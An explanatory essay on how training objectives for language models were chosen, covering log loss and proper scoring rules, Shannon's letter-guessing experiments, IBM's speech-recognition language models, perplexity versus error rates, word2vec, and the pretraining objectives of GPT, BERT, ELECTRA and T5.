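# How training objectives for language models were chosen, and whether such choices can be made well in advance

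## What a training objective is, and what log loss rewards

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective. The model is a very large formula whose output depends on numbers called parameters, which start out close to random and change during training. A language model has too many parameters for anyone to set by hand, so engineers choose an objective and a body of data, and the training procedure finds the parameter values. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the engineers want.

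The usual training objective for language models is log loss. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Log loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that did come next. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty puts enough weight on the parts of a task that matter most, and about how far in advance anyone can tell which objective to use.

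### From a loss to a trained model

Training proceeds in small steps. At each position in a batch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The training program computes the loss from the probability assigned to the token that actually appears in the text. It then uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, a method called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct tokens.

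The log loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the mean is 2 bits. Perplexity converts the mean loss into a number of equally likely choices. Here it is 2 to the power of 2, or 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the ranking of models.

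Halving the probability of the correct token always adds one bit to the loss, whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. If the model gives the correct token a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only about 0.015 bits. Training also pushes the correct token's score up more strongly when its probability is low, with strength 7/8 at a probability of 1/8 but only 0.01 at 0.99. The loss doesn't depend on how important the token is, so a wrong digit in a dosage and a wrong choice between "big" and "large" count equally if the model gave the correct token the same probability.

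### Maximum likelihood and the floor under the loss

The product of the three probabilities in the example is 1/64, the probability the model gave to the whole text. Its negative logarithm is 6 bits, the sum of the three losses. So the parameters with the lowest log loss are exactly those that make the training text most probable. Choosing parameters this way is called maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians had long used it for purposes unrelated to language before it was applied to language models. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes it as the foundation of classical parametric inference.

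The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "She is excellent at her role as a" and that may go on with "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer", each at its own frequency. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's. The average log loss, also called cross-entropy, then splits into two parts:

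cross-entropy = entropy of P + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, and no model can remove it. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. If a context has two possible continuations, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and a model gives each 1/2, the cross-entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.81 bits are entropy and 0.19 bits are divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence. Minimising log loss, maximising likelihood and minimising the divergence from data to model are equivalent.

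In practice, P is the set of frequencies observed in a training text, and a model that matched them perfectly might only have memorised the text. Thrampoulidis shows that the loss on this text reaches its lower bound only if the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies after every context. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a model with finite parameters can approach this bound but not reach it.

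### Why the true probabilities score best

Language modellers need to score probabilities so that stating one's real opinion is the best policy, and forecasters faced the same problem earlier. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome comes. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

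Many natural-looking scoring rules don't reward honest probability reports. If the score is the probability given to whatever occurs, and one of two possible continuations has a true probability of 3/4, reporting 3/4 scores 0.625 on average, while reporting complete certainty scores 0.75. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning that the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other. In the same example, the average loss is 0.81 bits for the honest report, 0.94 bits for a report of 0.9, and infinite for a report of certainty.

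The Brier score, which uses squared differences between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper, as is the spherical score, which divides the probability of the observed outcome by the length of the whole probability vector. Unlike them, log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what actually occurred. Every rule that is both proper and local is the log score up to a change of scale and a term the forecast cannot affect. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to the statistician José Bernardo. The paper also explains that locality matters for text because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute a score that needs the probability of every sequence. Log loss needs only the probability of the sequence that occurred. This is a practical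 reason to use log loss, and it is weaker than it looks, because Shao and colleagues apply the other scores to one token at a time, where there are only as many alternatives as tokens in the vocabulary.

### What an imperfect model gets wrong

Strictly proper objectives all have the same optimum, the true distribution. If a model can represent that distribution and has enough data and training to find it, any of these objectives will get every part of it right, including rare events. A model that lacks the capacity, data or training will get something wrong, and the objective determines which errors it makes. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes this distinction and illustrates it by fitting a single bell curve to data from several clusters. Minimising KL divergence produced a wide curve that covered all the data and the empty space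 between clusters. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, produced a narrow curve that covered one cluster and missed the rest.

The direction of the KL divergence makes the same difference. The forward divergence D(P‖Q) is the one that log loss minimises. The reverse divergence D(Q‖P) takes the average over the model's own outputs. Consider four possible continuations, two common and two rare, and two flawed models of them:

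| | A | B | C | D | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.86 bits | 1.84 bits |
| Narrow model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.27 bits | 0.90 bits |

Forward KL divergence is lower for the spread-out model, even though half of that model's output is continuations that almost never occur. Reverse KL divergence is lower for the narrow model, which gives almost no probability to continuation D. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to something possible, and reverse KL becomes infinite when the model gives any probability to something impossible.

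Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued from this asymmetry that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for generating realistic samples, because it leads an imperfect model to cover everything in the data, which makes it also produce things never found there. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) counters that the reverse divergence lets a model drop whatever data it fits badly, and that a model can easily produce good samples once it has dropped all but a few kinds of output. Both arguments seem right, for different uses. As Huszár concedes, the reverse divergence is also hard to use in practice, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, and for natural text people have only samples.

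A model with good log loss can still produce bad samples. Theis and colleagues describe a model that draws from an excellent distribution 1% of the time and from noise the other 99%. Its loss on a whole image is at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than that of the excellent distribution alone, while real image models can differ by thousands of bits. The same bound applies to a long document. The example is artificial, but it shows that a defect a user would notice at once can barely change the loss.

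Strictly proper rules can also differ on which of two flawed models is better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which outcomes follow a standard bell curve, one forecaster uses a curve that is too wide by some factor, and another uses a curve that is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast gets the better log score, the narrow one does better under a rule common in weather forecasting, and the two get equal spherical scores.

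A proper loss also does not guarantee that a restricted model will be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 40% probability happen about 40% of the time. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which the true probability is 1/2 over a middle range and the outcome is certain on either side. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is miscalibrated there, although answering 1/2 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated. Large neural networks are often calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is because such networks could easily learn any simple correction to their own outputs, so good training leaves no such correction to make.

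The log, Brier and spherical scores have the same optimum, but real language models fall far enough short of it that the choice of score affects the result. Shao and colleagues tested this by training translation and summarisation models from scratch with each score. The models trained with the log score learned fastest and ended best on all three datasets, though with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for that score. Shao and colleagues then took models already trained on log loss and continued training them with another score. English–German translation quality rose from 27.6 to about 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, even though the models' log scores got markedly worse.

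An objective can help even when its optimum is the wrong model. Scheduled sampling, a method that sometimes feeds a model its own output during training, contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest. Huszár proved that its objective is improper and that, in the limit, it favours a model that ignores the preceding words. He guessed that the training had stopped well short of that limit.

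### Pretraining, post-training and three meanings of "in advance"

Developers now build language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses general text, usually with log loss on the next token or on tokens hidden from the middle of a passage. Post-training then adapts the pretrained model for use, with log loss on examples of good answers or with other objectives, such as scores derived from human comparisons. A downstream task is something people want done, such as translation, as distinct from the prediction task in pretraining. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a period after 2017 when designing objectives for these stages, or "objective engineering", became a main focus of the field.

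Choosing an objective well in advance can mean choosing it before training a given model, when the engineers may know the model's size and purpose and lack only the result. Liu and colleagues remark that pretraining takes so long that experiments with different model structures are expensive. The same must hold for different objectives, which makes the choice difficult. A team can run small pilots with several objectives, but will rarely train its largest model several times to compare them.

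Choosing an objective in advance can also mean choosing it before anyone knows what people will use the model for. A general pretrained model has no single application, and its users keep finding new ones after its release. The standard advice, to fit the objective to the intended application, therefore doesn't help. Theis and colleagues and Huszár all give this advice, and *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), a paper on judging image generators, draws the same lesson for evaluation. Whoever picks the pretraining objective is deciding which errors to accept on tasks that nobody has yet listed.

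The most demanding sense of choosing an objective in advance is choosing it before knowing how larger models will behave. In theory, the closer models come to the true distribution, the less they should depend on which proper objective was used to train them. Shao and colleagues provide a little evidence for this. They gave two pretrained models from Meta, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, the same post-training on 52,000 example instructions, using either log loss or one of its rivals. On four translation tasks, the Brier score beat log loss by an average of 3.3 BLEU points with 7 billion parameters and 1.6 points with 13 billion. The smaller gap in the larger model fits this prediction, but two models are far too few to establish a trend. A pilot on the smaller model would also have overstated the gain on the larger one by a factor of two.

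## 1948 to 2013: prediction as a measurement, then as an engineering target

Researchers measured how predictable English is decades before anyone trained a large model to predict it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, defined the entropy of a language, which is the lowest average log loss a model of that language can achieve. Entropy is also the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient possible code for a text, so it mattered to designers of communication systems.

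### Guessing letters and filling blanks

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. To a guesser who knows nothing about English, all 27 are equally likely, which gives 4.76 bits of uncertainty per symbol. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits, and knowing the two preceding letters reduces it to about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for groups of more than three letters, so he could not use letter counts to extend these estimates to longer contexts.

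He turned to people instead, because anyone who speaks English has absorbed a great deal of its statistics. A subject guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage in order, moving on only after getting it right. In one run of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. The guess counts hold the same information as the text, because someone who guessed exactly as the subject did could use them to recover every letter.

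For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages of 15 letters each from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In another test, the subject knew the 100 preceding letters, and the first guess of the next letter was right 80 times out of 100.

Guess counts don't determine the entropy exactly, because a guesser reveals which letter seems likeliest but not how likely it seems. Suppose the first guess is right three times in four, and the second guess is right the rest of the time. Perhaps one letter has a 3/4 chance at every position and another has a 1/4 chance, which makes the entropy 0.81 bits. Or perhaps half the positions are certain and half are coin flips, which produces the same guess counts with an entropy of only 0.5 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy must lie between two such extremes.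 If q₁ is the share of letters found on the first guess, q₂ the share found on the second, and so on, then

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With 100 letters of context, the bounds were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These figures are rough. In theory, neither bound can rise as the context grows, but the measured upper bound rose from 1.7 to 2.1 bits when the subject knew 14 letters instead of 13. Shannon attributed this to the small samples. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though his rough calculations suggested that it also held for people. He noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary English.

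Cover and King (1978) pointed out in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* that more guessing could never have closed the gap between the bounds. They had subjects bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. A bettor who stakes half of their capital on the correct letter multiplies that capital by 13.5. In bits, the growth of the capital equals log₂ 27 minus the log loss, so the log loss can be calculated directly from the final sum. Bettors do best in the long run by dividing their money according to their real probabilities, which is the property that makes log loss strictly proper.

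*The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of language-model objectives, treats Shannon's game as the origin of next-token prediction. The task is the same, but Shannon did not train a model, as the essay acknowledges, and his subjects ranked letters without giving them probabilities. In the 2020s, researchers compared people with language models on much the same game.

Two years after Shannon's paper, Wilson Taylor, a communication student at the University of Illinois, had people predict words to measure how readable a passage is (*Cloze Procedure*, Taylor 1953). According to *The Objective Wars*, he replaced every fifth word with a blank and used the percentage of blanks that readers filled in correctly as the score. In his notes on the paper, Andy Matuschak traces the name "cloze" to "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern, such as a broken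 circle. Matuschak also stresses that the deletions were mechanical. In an ordinary completion test, an examiner chooses which words to remove in order to check particular knowledge, so the score depends on those choices as well as on the text.

Taylor compared cloze scores with two readability formulas, Flesch and Dale–Chall, which rely on surface features such as sentence length. *The Objective Wars* reports that the methods broadly agreed on ordinary prose but disagreed on passages by James Joyce and Gertrude Stein, which the formulas rated as easy but readers found hard to fill in. In *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"*, Taylor (1956) added that the test gauges the "entropy" of prose, which ties it to Shannon's work. Masked-word prediction, a leading pretraining objective from 2018, descends from this test.

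### Why speech recognition needed a language model

Prediction became a component of a machine at IBM in the 1970s. The company had started a speech recognition group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took it over that summer. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that IBM feared a time when its customers would need no more computing power, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Most of IBM's rivals, in a project funded by the US defence research agency ARPA, matched sounds against templates and wrote rules by hand. Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a sound recording A, their recogniser looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of

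P(A|W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives P(A|W), the probability of the sounds A if the speaker said W. The language model gives P(W), the probability that someone would say W. Suppose the sounds fit "an ice man" twice as well as "a nice man", but the language model makes "a nice man" 50 times as probable. Then, given the sounds, "a nice man" is 25 times as probable as "an ice man".

*A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) set out this method in full. By Bayes' rule, the sentence with the highest product is the most probable one given the sound, and if both factors are correct, no other rule gets more sentences right. The recogniser therefore needed real probabilities from its language model, which log loss rewards. As Jelinek also explained, P(W) is the product of the probability of each word given the words before it, so language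 modelling reduces to predicting the next word. The split also let the group train the language model on plain text, without recordings.

The IBM group also coined the word "perplexity", at first to measure how hard a recognition task was. The ARPA teams used a "branching factor", the plain average of how many words their grammar allowed at each point. If half the points in a grammar allow one word and the other half allow 99 equally likely words, the branching factor is 50. Perplexity, which averages the logarithms instead, is about 10. According to Jelinek, the artificial grammar IBM first used had a perplexity of about 7, and ARPA's had a perplexity of 2.

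The engineers knew P(W) exactly for an artificial grammar because they had written the grammar. Around 1978, the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate P(W). Perplexity on fresh text became a test of the estimate, and it took little computation because it didn't require running a recogniser.

Their estimate was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it by counting three-word sequences in a body of text. Many valid sequences never occur in that text, and a single count of zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero, so the recogniser is bound to get it wrong. The group therefore used a weighted average of the three-word, two-word and one-word frequencies. If these are 0, 0.01 and 0.001, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the word gets a probability of 0.0031. Log loss is infinite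 when a word that occurs was given a probability of zero, so the objective and the task both require avoiding zeros.

Jelinek says his colleagues were "sure" a grammatical approach would beat these crude models, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences for that purpose. But part-of-speech information did not help, and decision trees helped too little to justify the added complexity.

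In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) estimated the entropy of English as Shannon had, but with a trigram model instead of a human guesser. No model's log loss can fall below the entropy, so every language model gives an upper bound. Theirs was 1.75 bits per character, which isn't directly comparable with Shannon's 1.3 because they also counted capitals and punctuation. They treated the bound as a score for engineers to improve, proposing the corpus they had used as a standard for measuring progress in language modelling and hoping that others would reach steadily lower bounds.

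### Perplexity against recognition errors

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It is closer than perplexity to what users care about. Lower perplexity often brings fewer errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed only the recogniser's language model. Replacing a two-word model with a trigram model cut perplexity from 110 to 58 and word errors from 7.4% to 5.1%.

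But by the late 1990s, researchers had found many exceptions. For *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld built more than thirty language models of various kinds and compared each one's perplexity with its word error rate in a recogniser. Perplexity predicted errors very well among models that counted word sequences in text from the same domain as the test, but much less well when the comparison included other kinds of model. The researchers also tried several replacements for perplexity, including a simulation of the recogniser's choices that needed no recordings. Some predicted errors better than perplexity across the varied models, but the researchers judged none accurate enough to rely on.

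*A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, 1999) describes the same pattern, with a good correlation for simple word-sequence models and a poor one for more complicated models. This matters for choosing an objective in advance, because log loss looked like a safe proxy while all the models were of one type and became unreliable just when researchers tried something new.

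The mismatch arises because a recogniser only has to rank the right words above their competitors. Suppose the speaker said "their", and the sound fits "their" and "there" equally well. If one language model gives "their" a probability of 0.10 and "there" 0.05, the recogniser gets the word right. If another gives them 0.20 and 0.30, its log loss on the word is one bit lower, but the recogniser picks "there". A model can also improve its perplexity a good deal by raising the probability of words that have no similar-sounding alternatives, without changing the transcript.

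The proposed repairs took competing words into account. Ito and colleagues compared the model's score for the actual word with its highest score for any word in the same context. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) developed measures that were as easy to compute as perplexity and correlated considerably better with word errors. They also used these measures, instead of likelihood, to set the weights when combining several language models.

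Perplexity remained the usual test, which restricted the kinds of model people could propose. *perplexity versus error rate for language modeling* (2014), a post on the blog nlpers, objected that good prediction methods could not compete if they didn't produce probabilities, because perplexity can't be calculated without them, even though the real application didn't need them. The post cites Roark, Saraclar and Collins, who in 2007 ignored perplexity and judged their model by a speech recogniser's errors.

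### Training on the mistakes that matter

Changing the test still leaves the training objective as it was. IBM's own speech group had begun to change the objective in the 1980s, starting with the acoustic model. Maximum likelihood training adjusts that model to raise P(A|W), the probability of each recording given its correct transcript. Bahl, Brown, de Souza and Mercer (1986), in *Maximum Mutual Information Estimation of Hidden Markov Model Parameters for Speech Recognition*, raised a different quantity:

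log [ P(A|W) / Σ P(A|W′) P(W′) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over every word sequence W′ the speaker might have said, including the correct one. This quantity rises when the model makes the recording more probable under the correct words or less probable under the wrong ones.

In a simple example, a recording of "bet" has "pet" as its only competitor, and the language model gives the two words equal probability. The acoustic model initially gives the recording a probability of 0.02 under "bet" and 0.01 under "pet", so "bet" has two thirds of the total. Changing these values to 0.04 and 0.036 doubles the likelihood but lowers the share of "bet" to 53%. Changing them instead to 0.015 and 0.001 lowers the likelihood but raises the share to 94%. The first change is better under maximum likelihood, and the second is better under maximum mutual information.

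The case for the new objective depends on the model being imperfect. The acoustic models of the time treated each hundredth of a second of sound as independent of its neighbours, given the model's internal state, which is false of real speech. Maximum mutual information trains such a model to avoid mistaking one word sequence for another. It takes more computation than maximum likelihood because the denominator covers a huge number of possible sentences, so in practice engineers include only the most likely competitors.

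Maximum mutual information is still a form of log loss, but it changes what the model has to predict. With the language model held constant, raising the mutual information is the same as lowering the log loss on the words given the sound, whereas the older method lowered the log loss on the sound given the words.

Machine translation had adopted IBM's formula, with a translation model in place of the acoustic one, and researchers then found that the formula worked better when each component had an adjustable weight. A system scored a candidate translation by λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + …, where each h is a feature, such as the log probability from one component, and each λ is its weight. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Franz Josef Och (2003) stopped choosing the weights by likelihood and instead chose those that gave the best score on an automatic measure of translation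 quality, such as BLEU. His reason was that likelihood is only loosely related to the quality of translations of new text.

Gradient descent doesn't work here because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every chosen translation the same, so the quality score stays flat and then jumps when a sentence's translation changes. Och's method finds these jumps directly. The system first lists its best candidate translations for each sentence. If only one weight λ varies, each candidate's total is a straight line. For example, the lines 3 + λ and 5 + 0.5λ cross at λ = 4, so the system chooses the second candidate below that value and the first above it. The program collects the points where the chosen candidate changes, across all sentences, computes the quality score in each interval between them, and moves the weight to the best interval. It does the same for the other weights, then translates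 the sentences again to find new candidates, repeating the process until no new ones appear.

Och found that a system usually did best on whichever measure he had trained it on. This supports his argument against likelihood, but it also means that the weights pick up any flaw in the measure. The method works for a handful of weights but would be impractical for a model with millions of parameters. The component models therefore still learned by likelihood from large bodies of text, and only the last step, which had few parameters and little data, used the measure that people cared about.

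### Neural prediction and its by-products

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) kept log loss as the objective but replaced counts of word sequences with a neural network. A trigram model treats words as unrelated symbols, so it learns nothing about a dog running in a room from a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom. The network gives each word a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and predicts the next word from the vectors of the words before it. Words used in similar ways acquire similar vectors, so the model can give a sensible probability to a sequence it has never seen. The researchers wanted better generalisation and did not dispute the objective, which their field already used to evaluate models.

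According to *The Objective Wars*, the network had 10 to 20% lower perplexity than the best counting models, and it kept improving with longer contexts after those models had stopped. Training took three weeks on 40 processors. The essay argues that nobody who had to ship a speech recogniser would accept that much computation for such a gain. Much of the computation was due to log loss itself, because the softmax needs a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position.

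Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, avoided this cost by giving up probabilities. Their network reads a short window of text and outputs a single score. For training, they took a real window, made a corrupted copy by replacing its middle word with a random one, and used the loss

max(0, 1 − score of the real window + score of the corrupted window)

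If the real window scores 3.0 and the other scores 2.5, the loss is 0.5. When the real window leads by 1 or more, the loss is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. These scores can't be used to compute perplexity, but Collobert and Weston didn't need it, because they wanted word vectors that would help with labelled tasks, such as finding who did what to whom in a sentence. Training on unlabelled text did improve their results.

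In a longer paper, *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues gave a second reason for the ranking loss, an early form of the complaint that log loss neglects what is rare. They argued that the most frequent phrases largely determine the value of the log loss, while rare but legal phrases matter just as much for learning syntax. They noted that human guessers beat simple counting models by only a fraction of a bit per character, and doubted that a model could learn grammar and facts about the world from such a small difference without a prohibitive amount of text. This was too pessimistic, because later developers did obtain enormous amounts of text, and models trained on it with log loss learned a good deal of both.

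Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec in 2013 solely to produce word vectors. *The Objective Wars* describes it as a heavily pruned version of Bengio's network, without the hidden layer. It offered two objectives. The continuous bag of words predicts a word from the four words on either side of it, ignoring their order, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Mikolov simplified the model because one that needs less computation can learn from far more text. To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, the program arranges the words as the leaves of a tree and predicts a path of yes-or-no choices. A vocabulary of a million words then takes about 20 choices instead of a million scores. The continuous bag of words trained in about a day on one machine, on a body of text some 50 times larger than Bengio's.

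A follow-up paper by the same group, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reduced the weight of very common words in training by skipping most of their occurrences. The training program keeps each occurrence with a probability of √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a small threshold. With t at 0.00001, it keeps about 1.4% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of the text. Mikolov and colleagues reasoned that common words such as "the" carry less information than rare ones, and they found that skipping them made training faster and improved the vectors of less frequent words. Skipping words also makes the predicted word probabilities inaccurate. This would have been unacceptable in a speech recogniser, but it did not matter here because users kept the table of vectors and discarded the predictor. However, the table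 has only one entry per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution.

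## 2014 to 2022: the contest over what to pretrain on

A network that reads a whole sentence can give "bank" one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". In the mid-2010s, researchers began to pretrain such networks. Most were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Researchers hoped that a network trained on one task with plenty of data would learn enough about language to help with tasks that had only a few thousand labelled examples. They did not know which training task would work best for this.

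The candidate pretraining tasks use a sentence such as "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" in different ways. In translation, the network reads the sentence and writes it in German. In natural language inference, it decides whether a second sentence, such as "You held a party", follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In skip-thought, a method from 2015, it predicts the sentences on either side. An autoencoder reads the sentence and writes it out again. In language modelling, the last candidate, the network predicts each word from the words before it.

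### Translation, inference or plain prediction

In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pretrained LSTMs on two tasks that need no labels, next-word prediction and autoencoding, and then trained them to classify texts such as film reviews. Both tasks helped, and autoencoding helped slightly more. Pretraining on labelled data at first looked better still. Zhang and Bowman (2018) note in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that InferSent, a 2017 method that pretrained networks on labelled inference data, got strikingly better results than skip-thought.

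In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data contained no sentiment labels. So prediction alone could teach a network something about meaning as well as spelling and grammar. But product reviews are full of praise and complaint, so the reviewer's opinion is very useful for predicting what comes next. Other kinds of text might not have produced such a unit.

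These experiments used different data and different networks, so they could not show which task was best. Zhang and Bowman took all their training text from the same source and kept the LSTMs as similar as the tasks allowed. They pretrained networks on translation, skip-thought, autoencoding and language modelling, using 1 million to 63 million sentences, but at most 5 million pairs for translation. Then they froze each network and trained a small classifier on its vectors to predict each word's part of speech, or one of 1,327 finer tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

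The best vectors came from a pair of language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Trained on 1 million sentences, the pair beat a translation model trained on 5 million and a skip-thought model trained on 63 million. The autoencoder did not consistently improve with more data. Its perplexity was already about 1.0, the lowest possible value, probably because it had learned to copy its input.

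Zhang and Bowman acknowledge that the test may have favoured language modelling, because a language model gets a separate loss for each word and the test also asked for one label per word. Even an untrained LSTM with random parameters came within 3 percentage points of the best model on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer tags. Zhang and Bowman think this happened because the classifier had enough labelled examples to memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. When they gave it only 1% of the examples, the untrained network fell behind all the trained ones.

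In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018), Wang, Hula and colleagues compared 19 pretraining tasks and combinations of tasks. They pretrained an LSTM on each, froze it, and tested it on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests including sentiment, paraphrase and inference. Language modelling on 30 million sentences had the best average of any single task, at 70.4. Pretraining on inference came next, at 69.1. Skip-thought scored 68.7 and English–German translation 68.1, while an untrained network scored 68.2. Repeated runs of the untrained network varied by about 0.4 points, so most of the tasks produced no detectable improvement on GLUE.

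One of the nine tests, which measures how well a network judges whether a sentence is grammatical, accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.2 points by which language modelling beat the untrained network. Language modelling raised the score on that test from 16.9 to 30.7. On a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning, it did slightly worse than no training. Scores on these two tests were negatively correlated (−0.60) across all the pretrained networks. A different selection of tests could easily have changed which objective scored best.

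Wang and colleagues also took BERT, a Google model described below, and trained it on a further task. Training on inference raised its GLUE average from 78.8 to 79.6, but English–German translation lowered it to 73.9, perhaps because this erased some of what the model had learned. They still judged that scaling up language modelling was probably the most straightforward route to further gains. They were right, although their evidence was only that language modelling led by about two points and that its score was still rising as they added text.

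### One sentence under four objectives

By 2018, researchers were replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, a network in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions. Engineers can control which positions each one draws on, and this setting has to suit the objective, because a model that can draw on the word it is supposed to predict can copy it instead of learning to predict it from context.

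OpenAI pretrained GPT (2018) on next-token prediction. Each prediction uses only the tokens to its left, so the training program can compute the loss for a whole passage in one pass. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model by training all its parameters further on labelled examples of a downstream task. GPT averaged 75.1 on eight of the GLUE tests, compared with 74.0 for the best earlier systems.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues objected in *BERT* (2018) that a left-to-right model can't use a later word, such as "party", when it represents an earlier one, such as "inviting". They expected this to hurt most in tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, where the words on both sides matter. But in a Transformer with several layers, if every position could see both sides, each word could indirectly see itself. They therefore hid some of the words, as Wilson Taylor had done in his cloze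 test.

BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model is trained with log loss to predict the original token at every chosen position. The program includes random and unchanged words because real text has no blanks. Since the model might have to predict any word it sees, it must maintain a useful vector for all of them. The mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. On MNLI, an inference test, it scored 84.2%, while using blanks alone scored 84.3%.

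BERT's second objective, next-sentence prediction, trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document. A sentence about a party might be paired with "The cake was excellent" or, half the time, with a random passage about glaciers. Devlin and colleagues added this task because question answering and inference depend on how two sentences are related, which predicting words does not directly teach.

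Masked-word models get a training signal from only the 15% of tokens that are masked. ELECTRA, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2020, gets a signal from every token. A small masked-word model fills in the blanks with plausible guesses, and the main model decides whether each token is original or a replacement. The idea resembles Collobert and Weston's corrupted windows, but ELECTRA's replacements are much harder to spot than random words. Its developers reported that ELECTRA performed about as well as the strongest masked-word models with less than a quarter of their computation.

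T5, another Google model, replaces each run of hidden tokens with a single numbered marker and writes out only the missing pieces. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, chose this form because it makes the output short and the training faster. Their illustration uses the party sentence, which looks like this under the different objectives:

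| Objective | What the model reads | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Thank you for inviting me to your party last | week (and likewise after every shorter beginning) |
| BERT | Thank you ___ ___ me to your party apple week | "for", "inviting" and "last", each in its place |
| ELECTRA | Thank you for inviting me to your party next week | "next" is a replacement, and every other word is original |
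| T5 | Thank you (1) me to your party (2) week | (1) for inviting (2) last (3) |

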